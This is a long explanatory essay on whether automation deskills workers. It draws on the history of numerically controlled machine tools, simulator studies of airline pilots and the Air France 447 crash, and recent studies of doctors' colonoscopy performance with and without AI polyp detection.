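At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas to pursue, while agents do more and more of the work. Factories divided metal cutting in a similar way after the Second World War, but the people who took over the planning were usually not the machinists who had done the job before. Until then, a skilled machinist took a drawing of a part and chose the order of the cuts, the speed of the machine and the rate at which the cutter advanced, then turned the handwheels and made adjustments as the metal came away.

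Engineers developed two ways of automating this work. One recorded a machinist's movements for the machine to repeat, and the other sent the machine instructions from an office. If a machine's design decides what happens to people's skills, then which method factories adopted should have mattered a great deal.

### Two ways to run a lathe

General Electric (GE) demonstrated the first method, record-playback, in 1947. An operator makes one part by hand while sensors turn the machine's movements into electrical signals, which a recorder stores on magnetic tape. When the tape is played back, motors move the cutter to match the recorded signals, and the machine makes the part again. GE's system was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. An operator could also record a stylus tracing a template. The engineers expected to be able to cut mistakes and pauses from the recording afterwards.

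In numerical control, a programmer takes the dimensions from the drawing and writes the cutter's path as a list of numbers, so nobody has to make the part first. A punched paper tape usually carried the numbers to the machine. The programmer specifies a straight cut by its two ends and breaks a curve into many short straight moves. To stay within a fortieth of a millimetre of a quarter circle with a radius of 50 mm, the cutter needs about 25 moves, each about 3 mm long. Curved aircraft parts needed so many moves that programmers relied on computers to calculate them. The manufacturer John Parsons proposed the idea to the US Air Force, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

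GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to need fewer machinists, though it sounds like a method that would protect them. One engineer called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". How many machinists a factory would still need depends on how often it makes something new. Suppose a factory has ten lathes and a machinist takes a day to record each new part. If every lathe changes to a new part every two days, the factory needs five recordings a day, which keeps five machinists busy. If each part runs for 100 days, the factory needs one recording every ten days, and a single machinist is idle most of the time. Few beginners would then get enough practice to replace that machinist, which would be a case of never-skilling. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked as a publicist at GE, used the idea in his novel *Player Piano*, in which lathes keep repeating the movements of a machinist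 the factory no longer employs.

### Noble's explanation

Most of this history comes from David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), which argues that numerical control won largely because it suited the people with power. Noble was openly partisan. He intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement and said that MIT fired him for writing it. But he interviewed many of the engineers and reported their technical objections along with their remarks about workers.

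GE began the project in the year it lost a bitter strike, and its managers wanted to regain control of the shop floor. Earl Troup of GE told Noble that with record-playback, the machinist would still set the speeds and the number of cuts, and therefore the output. Bethlehem Steel had already complained to GE that its operators finished only so many steel rolls a day, whatever managers wanted. An engineer from a machine-tool company summed up the objection to record-playback as "Do what I say, not what I do". Numerical control let people in an office set the pace instead.

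MIT's engineers had similar expectations. They wrote in their final report that the operator of a numerically controlled machine need not rank above a junior machinist, and that preparing the tapes was clerical work. Parsons's partner recalled that they would rather have law students than machinists run the machine, because law students would leave it alone.

The Air Force, which had the money, wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and in 1951 Lockheed asked for a machine that could control five directions of movement at once. Thomas Edwards, the Air Force official who monitored MIT's project, preferred record-playback because it was cheaper and needed no high-speed computer. With his help, the toolmaker Giddings & Lewis won the Lockheed order with a record-playback machine. The company then decided to have a computer produce the tapes from numbers instead, while GE's playback controls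 would run the machine much as before. The same hardware could therefore use tapes recorded from a machinist's movements or tapes prepared in an office, and the company chose to prepare them in the office.

In 1955 the Air Force created a market for numerical control by ordering it for 105 machines, including 42 that contractors already used, and placing them in aircraft factories at public expense. One engineer estimated that public spending on the technology had by then passed $62 million. The aircraft industry and the Air Force later adopted a common programming language, APT, which could describe five-axis work but served smaller firms poorly because it needed a large computer. In 1973, plants with fewer than 100 employees made up 83% of the metalworking industry but owned only 22% of its numerically controlled machines. Fewer than 1% of all American machine tools used numerical control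 at the time.

### Was it control or cost?

Record-playback had technical faults. A recording made from a template copied the template's errors. The motors and sensors introduced a small error when the tape was made and another when it was played. GE's equipment used about 200 electronic tubes, which worried people who had to keep a factory running. Recording also tied up a machine that could have been making parts. Most seriously, record-playback could repeat only what a machinist or a tracing device could do. Nobody can steer a cutter smoothly in five directions at once by hand, so the Air Force had a good reason to want numerical control for the most complicated aircraft parts.

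Most other parts were simpler. David Gossard, an engineer who later worked at MIT, estimated that about 80% of numerical-control work outside aerospace needed at most two-dimensional control plus a programmable depth. Noble argues convincingly that record-playback could have served many of these shops, and that engineers might have fixed its early faults for a fraction of the money spent on numerical control. But this doesn't show that a wish to control workers ended the project. GE also marketed its system badly, dealing only with toolmakers and not with the factories that might have used it, and the project ran short of money before its engineers could answer the criticisms.

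Noble's best evidence that managers would pay for control comes from Ford's use of numerically controlled machine tools. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's Dearborn tool and die shop, spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simple way to write programs for straight cuts. They programmed three typical parts, and the programming office did the same parts with its computer. The machinists' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. The shop used it for a year and a half. Then the union demanded in contract talks that workers keep the programming, Ford refused, and managers told Kuhn to go back to the office's method. The comparison covered only three parts, and Noble heard the story from Kuhn, who was still angry about it. Even so, Ford's decision is hard to explain by cost alone.

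Programming time mattered because a factory has to recover it from each batch. Suppose a machinist needs two hours to make a part by hand, while a numerically controlled machine needs half an hour per part and 30 hours of programming. Counting only hours, the two methods break even when

2n = 30 + 0.5n,

which gives a batch of n = 20 parts. If programming takes a quarter as long, as in Kuhn's test, they break even at five. A simpler method would therefore have made numerical control worthwhile for many more small orders.

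Small firms also had an economic reason to buy the machines, unrelated to disciplining workers. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the numerical-control business, wrote that the technology suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts. Hand work was still profitable for smaller batches, and a machine built for a single part made more sense for larger ones. Most tool and die companies had fewer than 50 employees, and he had never seen one adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He thought machinists gained skill because they now planned the cuts in the abstract before making them.

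Kuttner also claimed that small jobbing shops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them in a 1983 inventory. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by then a machine in a small plant was about as likely to be numerically controlled as one in a large plant. Smaller plants had raised their share of numerically controlled machines from about 22% to 40% in ten years, as prices fell. Noble's explanation is therefore much stronger for the 1950s, when the Air Force was paying, than for the 1980s, when small firms were spending their own money.

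### Braverman and the plant surveys

Noble's book added a detailed history to a more general theory. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, argued that managers in capitalist firms separate the planning of work from its execution. He saw this as the central idea of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Managers collect what workers know, plan each task in an office, and leave workers to follow instructions. Numerical control was one of Braverman's main examples, because managers could now build this separation into the machine.

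Separating planning from machine work can save money even if nobody produces more. Suppose a job takes two hours of planning and six hours at the machine. A machinist who does both at $20 an hour costs $160. A programmer at $25 an hour and an operator at $12 cost $50 and $72, or $122 together. Employers may want the division to reduce the wage bill as well as to gain control. The saving disappears if the operator cannot deal with a worn cutter or a mistake in the program, and the machine spoils expensive metal before the programmer arrives. Ralph Cross, who ran a machine-tool company, warned his industry in 1957 that engineers could not program efficiently without the factory workers' knowledge.

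In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Maryellen Kelley studied American plants that used computer-controlled machines and found that office and shop-floor workers shared control. She concluded that neither a strict version of Taylor's system nor its opposite, in which workers run the machines themselves, described the plants well. If Braverman was right about the general trend, office staff should have taken over the programming in most plants and kept it.

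In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Kelley examined which plants let shop-floor workers program machines. She used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries, balanced by size. She attributed the differences to four kinds of influence: technology and costs, the plant's internal job structure, the way managers and workers settled disputes, and the wider organisation. Her findings count against both the idea that the machine dictates the job and the idea that every employer wants the same thing. However, the managers may have exaggerated how much they let workers do, and permission to program is only one part of skill.

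The effects also differed between workers. Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, compared 30 machinists, eight machine operators and seven engineers. CNC, or computer numerical control, is the later form of the technology, in which the machine has its own computer. People who had begun their careers by learning on the job were less likely to be involved in programming. So a plant could need more skill than before while workers other than its older machinists had the new skill. A group of 45 is too small to show how common this was, and younger people also worked with CNC machines more often, which makes it hard to separate the effects of training from those of age.

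Both kinds of study are better evidence about who had the interesting work than about whether machinists were deskilled in the strict sense. Martin and Beach used pencil-and-paper tasks, and Kelley asked managers about jobs. Settling whether machinists were deskilled would require testing their unassisted performance, by asking people who had spent years with computer control to make a part on a manual lathe.

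### Lathes designed for machinists

Some engineers tried to design machines that kept planning and execution together. F. P. Caruthers, working at Bendix in the 1960s, gave operators controls to override the taped instructions. Gossard built a system in which a machinist "cut" a part on a screen with knobs and levers, and the computer then wrote the program. Machinists who had never programmed learned to use it in a few hours. Gossard could not find enough support to develop it, though he later learned that some Japanese workshops were using a similar method.

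Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, England, set out in the early 1980s to build a manufacturing system whose operators would not be subordinate to the machines. It centred on a computer-controlled lathe that the operator would program on the shop floor. The project also produced software that gave skilled machinists information for choosing cutting conditions but left the decision to them. *Designing human-centred technology* (Rosenbrock, 1989) describes the project at book length.

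Mike Cooley had been a design engineer and union activist at Lucas Aerospace, where workers drew up plans for socially useful products. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) warned that deskilling had spread from the shop floor to intellectual work, including the work of designers like himself. He argued that engineers should design computer systems around what people do well.

A larger European project then applied this idea to a whole factory. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, its prototype linked personal computers on the shop floor and covered design, machining and production planning for firms that made small and medium batches. Operators could program one machine or a group, and plan and schedule their own work. The developers installed the prototype at user sites, next to conventional equipment. This showed that the approach could work in a real factory,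 but CORDIS does not compare output, cost or skill with an ordinary system. Ristic, Slatter and colleagues (1989), in *A Human-Centred Approach to the Design of Advanced Manufacturing Systems*, argued that designing for the technology first can damage a factory's performance and its ability to respond to the market. If so, firms had a self-interested reason to buy human-centred systems.

The complete systems nevertheless did not become the industry standard. One likely reason is that firms could buy the most useful part without the rest. By the 1980s, toolmakers were selling controls that let an operator write a program at the machine by answering questions on a screen. A firm could buy these controls without letting operators schedule the work or closing its programming office.

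### UTOPIA

Scandinavian print workers tried to influence computer layout technology before it was finished. Newspapers were using it to replace the hand assembly of pages, which threatened to make typographers unnecessary. From 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with Swedish and Danish researchers on a project called UTOPIA. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the union wanted the new tools to protect and improve the work of skilled graphic workers.

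About fifteen people took part. They built a laboratory where typographers could try out page make-up, image processing and ways of organising the work around them. According to *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by participants, this let the workers develop concrete requirements instead of reacting to a finished system. They also used mock-ups, some made of cardboard, to act out a day's work with machines that did not exist yet. The project cooperated with Liber, a state-owned Swedish company that was developing a text and image system, and its work reached production at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The union sent the final project newsletter to all of its roughly 50,000 members.

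UTOPIA's partners were unusual. Liber belonged to the state, *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic paper, and the Danish newspaper involved belonged to its staff. A commercial publisher who wanted fewer typographers had no reason to choose a system designed to keep them. Desktop publishing also arrived in 1985, and soon anybody with a personal computer could lay out a page, so an editor could give the layout to a journalist however good the typographers' tools were.

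The method of designing with future users was much more successful than the product. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* traces the method from four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories in 1970 to what designers now call participatory design. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* presents it as part of a commitment to industrial democracy, but a company can easily leave out that commitment and use the method to make software easier to operate without promising anybody a job.

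### The buyer's share of the decision

Designers could decide whether operators could program a machine, how long it took to learn, and whether operators could override a bad instruction. These choices limited managers, who could not give programming to machinists if it required a large computer and a mathematician. But many computer controls came with a key that locked the program against changes. Depending on who had the key, the same lathe could let a machinist change the program in one workshop and leave an operator with little to do except load metal in another.

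Buyers also decided how fully to use the machines. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) reports Ramchandran Jaikumar's comparison of flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machines that can switch between parts. American plants made an average of 10 different parts on each system, compared with 93 in Japanese plants. Making 93 parts requires writing and correcting far more programs, which gives workers more chances to learn if the plant lets them do that work.

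The biggest buyer could also determine which designs toolmakers developed. Once the Air Force had paid for numerical control, they had little reason to finish developing alternatives. Gisholt and Warner & Swasey had both built lathes that machinists could program by recording a job or setting it up at the machine, but by 1965 both companies had dropped the idea. The owner of a small workshop could still decide which employees wrote the programs, but he could no longer buy either of those lathes.

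## Airline pilots and automatic flight

Airlines routinely test pilots without their machines, which is hard to do with factory workers. In a simulator, an instructor can switch off the autopilot or stop an engine, then measure how far the aircraft strays from its path. Pilots have also spent decades supervising machines that do much of their work. On a modern airliner, a flight management computer follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power.

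### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that supervising a machine is often harder than doing its job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but he has had little practice because the machine did all the ordinary work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects back and forth, and can't easily tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault.

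Knowledge fades too when it isn't used. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

People can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for overruling it. Doctors who use AI to look for polyps face the same problem.

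Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never acquire those skills. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least experience at work. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual on their own initiative at night when no manager was present.

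### Testing pilots without the automation

Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the two separately. They asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, to fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots were still fairly good at reading the instruments and moving the controls. During the descent towards the airport, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the automation on and 7 of 48 without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot where to steer. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying without these aids at least sometimes.

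They did much worse at the mental tasks that the computer normally does for them. Without it, they had to navigate by radio beacons, keep track of their position on a chart and work out what came next. Nearly all of them could tune in a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one completed the whole procedure without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing by two miles or more, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart.

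Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, and made an altimeter lag behind the aircraft's true height. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Five never checked another altimeter, and all five strayed from their assigned height. In another test, every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false speeds until they set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said their airline training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

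Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment they cite, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their physical skill and forgot much of the procedure. The Boeing 747 pilots whose thoughts wandered most during the simulator sessions also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve their mental skills by closely following what the computer does. This is plausible, but the correlation may instead exist because less able pilots are more prone to both daydreaming and mistakes.

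The physical skills also need some practice. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner rated 22% of them as merely tolerable, although all had just passed their annual licence check. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with performance, but recent hand-flying did, particularly with airspeed control. The average pilot had made about 25 flights in the previous month and flown only three approaches by hand.

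In a German study, more experienced pilots did not fly better by hand either. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. On a hand-flown approach, seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the limits for a licence test. However, the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft.

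*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, dealt with part of this problem by also including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Among 126 randomly selected pilots, the strongest predictor of precision was whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. But long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot, because each flight takes so long. The study is therefore good evidence that lack of practice weakens the skill, but weaker evidence about how much automation is to blame.

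In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots said that flying automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. But pilots may still overestimate the skills they have left. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen's research also found that pilots rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified.

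### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders nearly two years later. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

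Shortly after 2:00, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying the plane was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while his colleague had more than twice as many. The captain had not formally said which of them was in charge.

At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

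The aircraft needed only gentle corrections to keep its wings level, but the pilot pushed the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds.

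At 2:10:51 the stall warning began and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. By the time the captain returned, less than a minute after the warning began, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

The warning then stopped, although the stall had become worse. The measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning restarted. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

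The pilot handled the aircraft badly, but it isn't clear that he had lost a skill. Airline pilots didn't fly by hand at high altitude, where a much smaller change in the wings' angle can cause a stall. The two co-pilots had practised stalls in an airliner simulator only at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the stall warning was coming. This looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. The more experienced co-pilot had flown the outward journey to satisfy a rule about recent practice, but the rule didn't require flying by hand in cruise.

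Confusing displays made the problem worse. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and then came back, and during the stall warning they pointed to a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees. BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never realized that the procedure applied. Other crews had also doubted stall warnings in earlier incidents that BEA studied.

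Both co-pilots had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but they knew the scenario in advance, and the exercise didn't reproduce all the alarms a real failure could set off. It did little to prepare them for a surprise. In the real emergency, the second pilot read out warning messages in no clear order, called repeatedly for the captain, and at one point took over the controls without saying so. The first pilot took them back almost immediately, also without saying so.

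The probe failure that led to the crash might have been avoidable. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies, and that a programme to modify them began two days before the crash. The European regulator, EASA, had confirmed that such failures were serious but had decided not to require the probes' replacement.

Air France 447 therefore illustrates Bainbridge's argument about sudden takeovers well, but it is poor evidence that automation had eroded these pilots' skills. In the simulator test with false airspeeds, 14 of Casner's 16 pilots did lower the nose at the first stall warning. They may have found this easier because they knew they were in an experiment.

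### Safer flights with less practised pilots

Flying became far safer during the same decades in which pilots did less of it by hand. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell nearly fortyfold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation doesn't account for all of this improvement. Engines also became more reliable, new instruments warned pilots about mountains and other aircraft, and airlines trained junior pilots to challenge their captains. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker manual skills have made flying more dangerous overall.

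Flying can become safer even as pilots get worse at handling emergencies, as an invented example shows. Suppose hand-flown airliners crash once in every million flights, or 1,000 times in a billion. Airlines then introduce an autopilot that flies perfectly except for one failure in every 100,000 flights, or 10,000 failures in a billion. Well-practised pilots would crash after one failure in 1,000, or ten times in all. Pilots who are out of practice crash after one in 100, or 100 times in all, which is ten times as often as well-practised pilots would but a tenth as often as when airliners were flown by hand.

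Practising on passenger flights also carries a risk. If pilots could stay sharp by flying one flight in 20 by hand, those 50 million flights would produce 50 crashes. Adding the ten from autopilot failures makes about 60, fewer than the 100 expected if the autopilot were always on. But if pilots needed to hand-fly one flight in five, practice alone would cause 200 crashes, and leaving the autopilot on would be safer. Real practice is much less dangerous than these figures suggest, because pilots can choose good weather and switch the autopilot back on. Practising in a simulator removes the danger altogether, as long as what pilots learn there still works in a real aircraft.

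### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly required simulator practice and left decisions about hand-flying on passenger flights to the airlines. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a non-binding safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. EASA gave similar non-binding advice that year.

Later in 2013, the FAA issued a binding rule on simulator training, which airlines had to follow from March 2019. Pilots must practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand at low speed, on departure and arrival, and with unreliable airspeed readings. Congress had demanded better stall training after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009. Its captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up. The rule covers much of the training the Air France crew lacked, though pilots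 may still know what is coming during a required exercise.

The advice about passenger flights was harder to check. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The agency had also not ensured that airlines put enough emphasis on manual flying in training. In 2022 the FAA published more detailed guidance recommending that airlines give pilots regular opportunities to hand-fly, but this too was advisory. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but they may do so in a simulator and can meet the requirement with very little hand-flying in between.

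Airlines can also discourage hand-flying practice without forbidding it. Many use software that flags deviations from the expected path in flight data. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they are afraid of being flagged. Data from one large airline showed that 30% of its pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. If an airline recommends hand-flying but questions pilots about each small deviation, they have a good reason to leave the autopilot on.

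*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites research in which pilots who had done a lot of hand-flying in small aircraft often had better manual skills when they moved to automated airliners. Ebbatson's results suggest that this advantage would fade without recent practice.

Fatal accidents are now so rare that it could take many years to see whether the new training prevents any. Regulators could learn sooner by regularly testing randomly chosen pilots without automation and giving them an unexpected fault to handle. As well as steering, the tests would need to cover navigation and diagnosis, where the pilots in Casner's study were weakest.

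Manufacturers can also make flying by hand less necessary. Airbus, for example, offers a display that uses the wings' angle to the air to show a safe range of speeds when the airspeed probes fail. If aircraft could deal with nearly every fault themselves, losing the ability to fly by hand would matter less for safety, though pilots would be even less familiar with the few remaining emergencies.

Some manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for EASA did not find enough evidence that this would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The Air France accident happened during the cruise, while the captain was resting. The second co-pilot added to the confusion, but he also told his colleague to descend after noticing that the aircraft was climbing, which a pilot flying alone would have had to notice himself.

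## Doctors who search for polyps with AI

Hospitals seldom test experienced doctors in simulators the way airlines test pilots, but doctors who perform colonoscopies have something close to a running score, called the adenoma detection rate. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which are harmless at first but can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has a rate of 25%. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

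Since about 2020, hospitals have been able to buy AI that draws a box around anything in the camera picture that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who had become used to AI did without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It came on automatically on randomly chosen days and stayed off on the others, so the doctors still did about half their colonoscopies without it. The study compared these unassisted procedures with ones the same doctors had performed in the three months before the AI was introduced.

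Before using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment from the same journal that called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

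The study took place inside a randomised trial, but its comparison between autumn and winter was an observational before-and-after comparison. The trial randomised only the days on which doctors had AI, so anything else that changed at the centres in those months could have caused the decline.

### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of the patients, so Budzyń and colleagues could not fully adjust for how likely each patient was to have an adenoma.

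Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that colonoscopies in the study had risen from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that the doctors might have been tired or rushed. The suspension partly answers this concern, because the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and at least some of these replaced screening that the centres had stopped doing. But the suspension also makes the change in patients more worrying, because those from the waiting lists may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas.

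Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends drawing the camera back. These times would have shown whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

The study also included only 19 doctors, and much of the fall came from those who had been doing best. At one centre the rate dropped from 39.7% to about 28%. The five women went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good three months is followed by an ordinary three.

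Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by about the same proportion, but the number of adenomas varies so much between patients that chance could explain its drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed the same. These matter most, but the large ones are also the easiest to see, so an inattentive doctor might still find them.

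Another of the study's figures is harder to explain by deskilling. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 adenomas both before and after. If doctors had begun to overlook individual adenomas, this average would probably have fallen too. The unchanged average fits a change in patients better, though the sample is too small to be sure.

In one of several letters to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors with AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, which would be sensible only while the AI was on. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said that their study generated hypotheses and that the field needed better trials to find out whether the effect was real. They did not address the change in patients or the missing withdrawal times, though the original paper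 lists both as limitations.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and these doctors were still practising it on about half their patients. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to having help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. On this account, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped looking as hard, which is closer to cognitive offloading than to deskilling. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was overlooked, but a habit should be much easier to restore than a skill.

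### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested whether the effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

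| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone.

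The trial is reassuring, but it could have missed a loss. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything between a fall to 23% and a rise to 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more also leaves out the small ones that an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss.

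*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, makes it harder to blame the switching between days with and without AI. Half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms had AI for three years, so assisted and unassisted procedures took place over the same period. The study analysed 4,712 of these procedures, matched so that the two groups of patients were similar. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% seemed to improve, while the others stayed about the same.

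But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. It also wrongly attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

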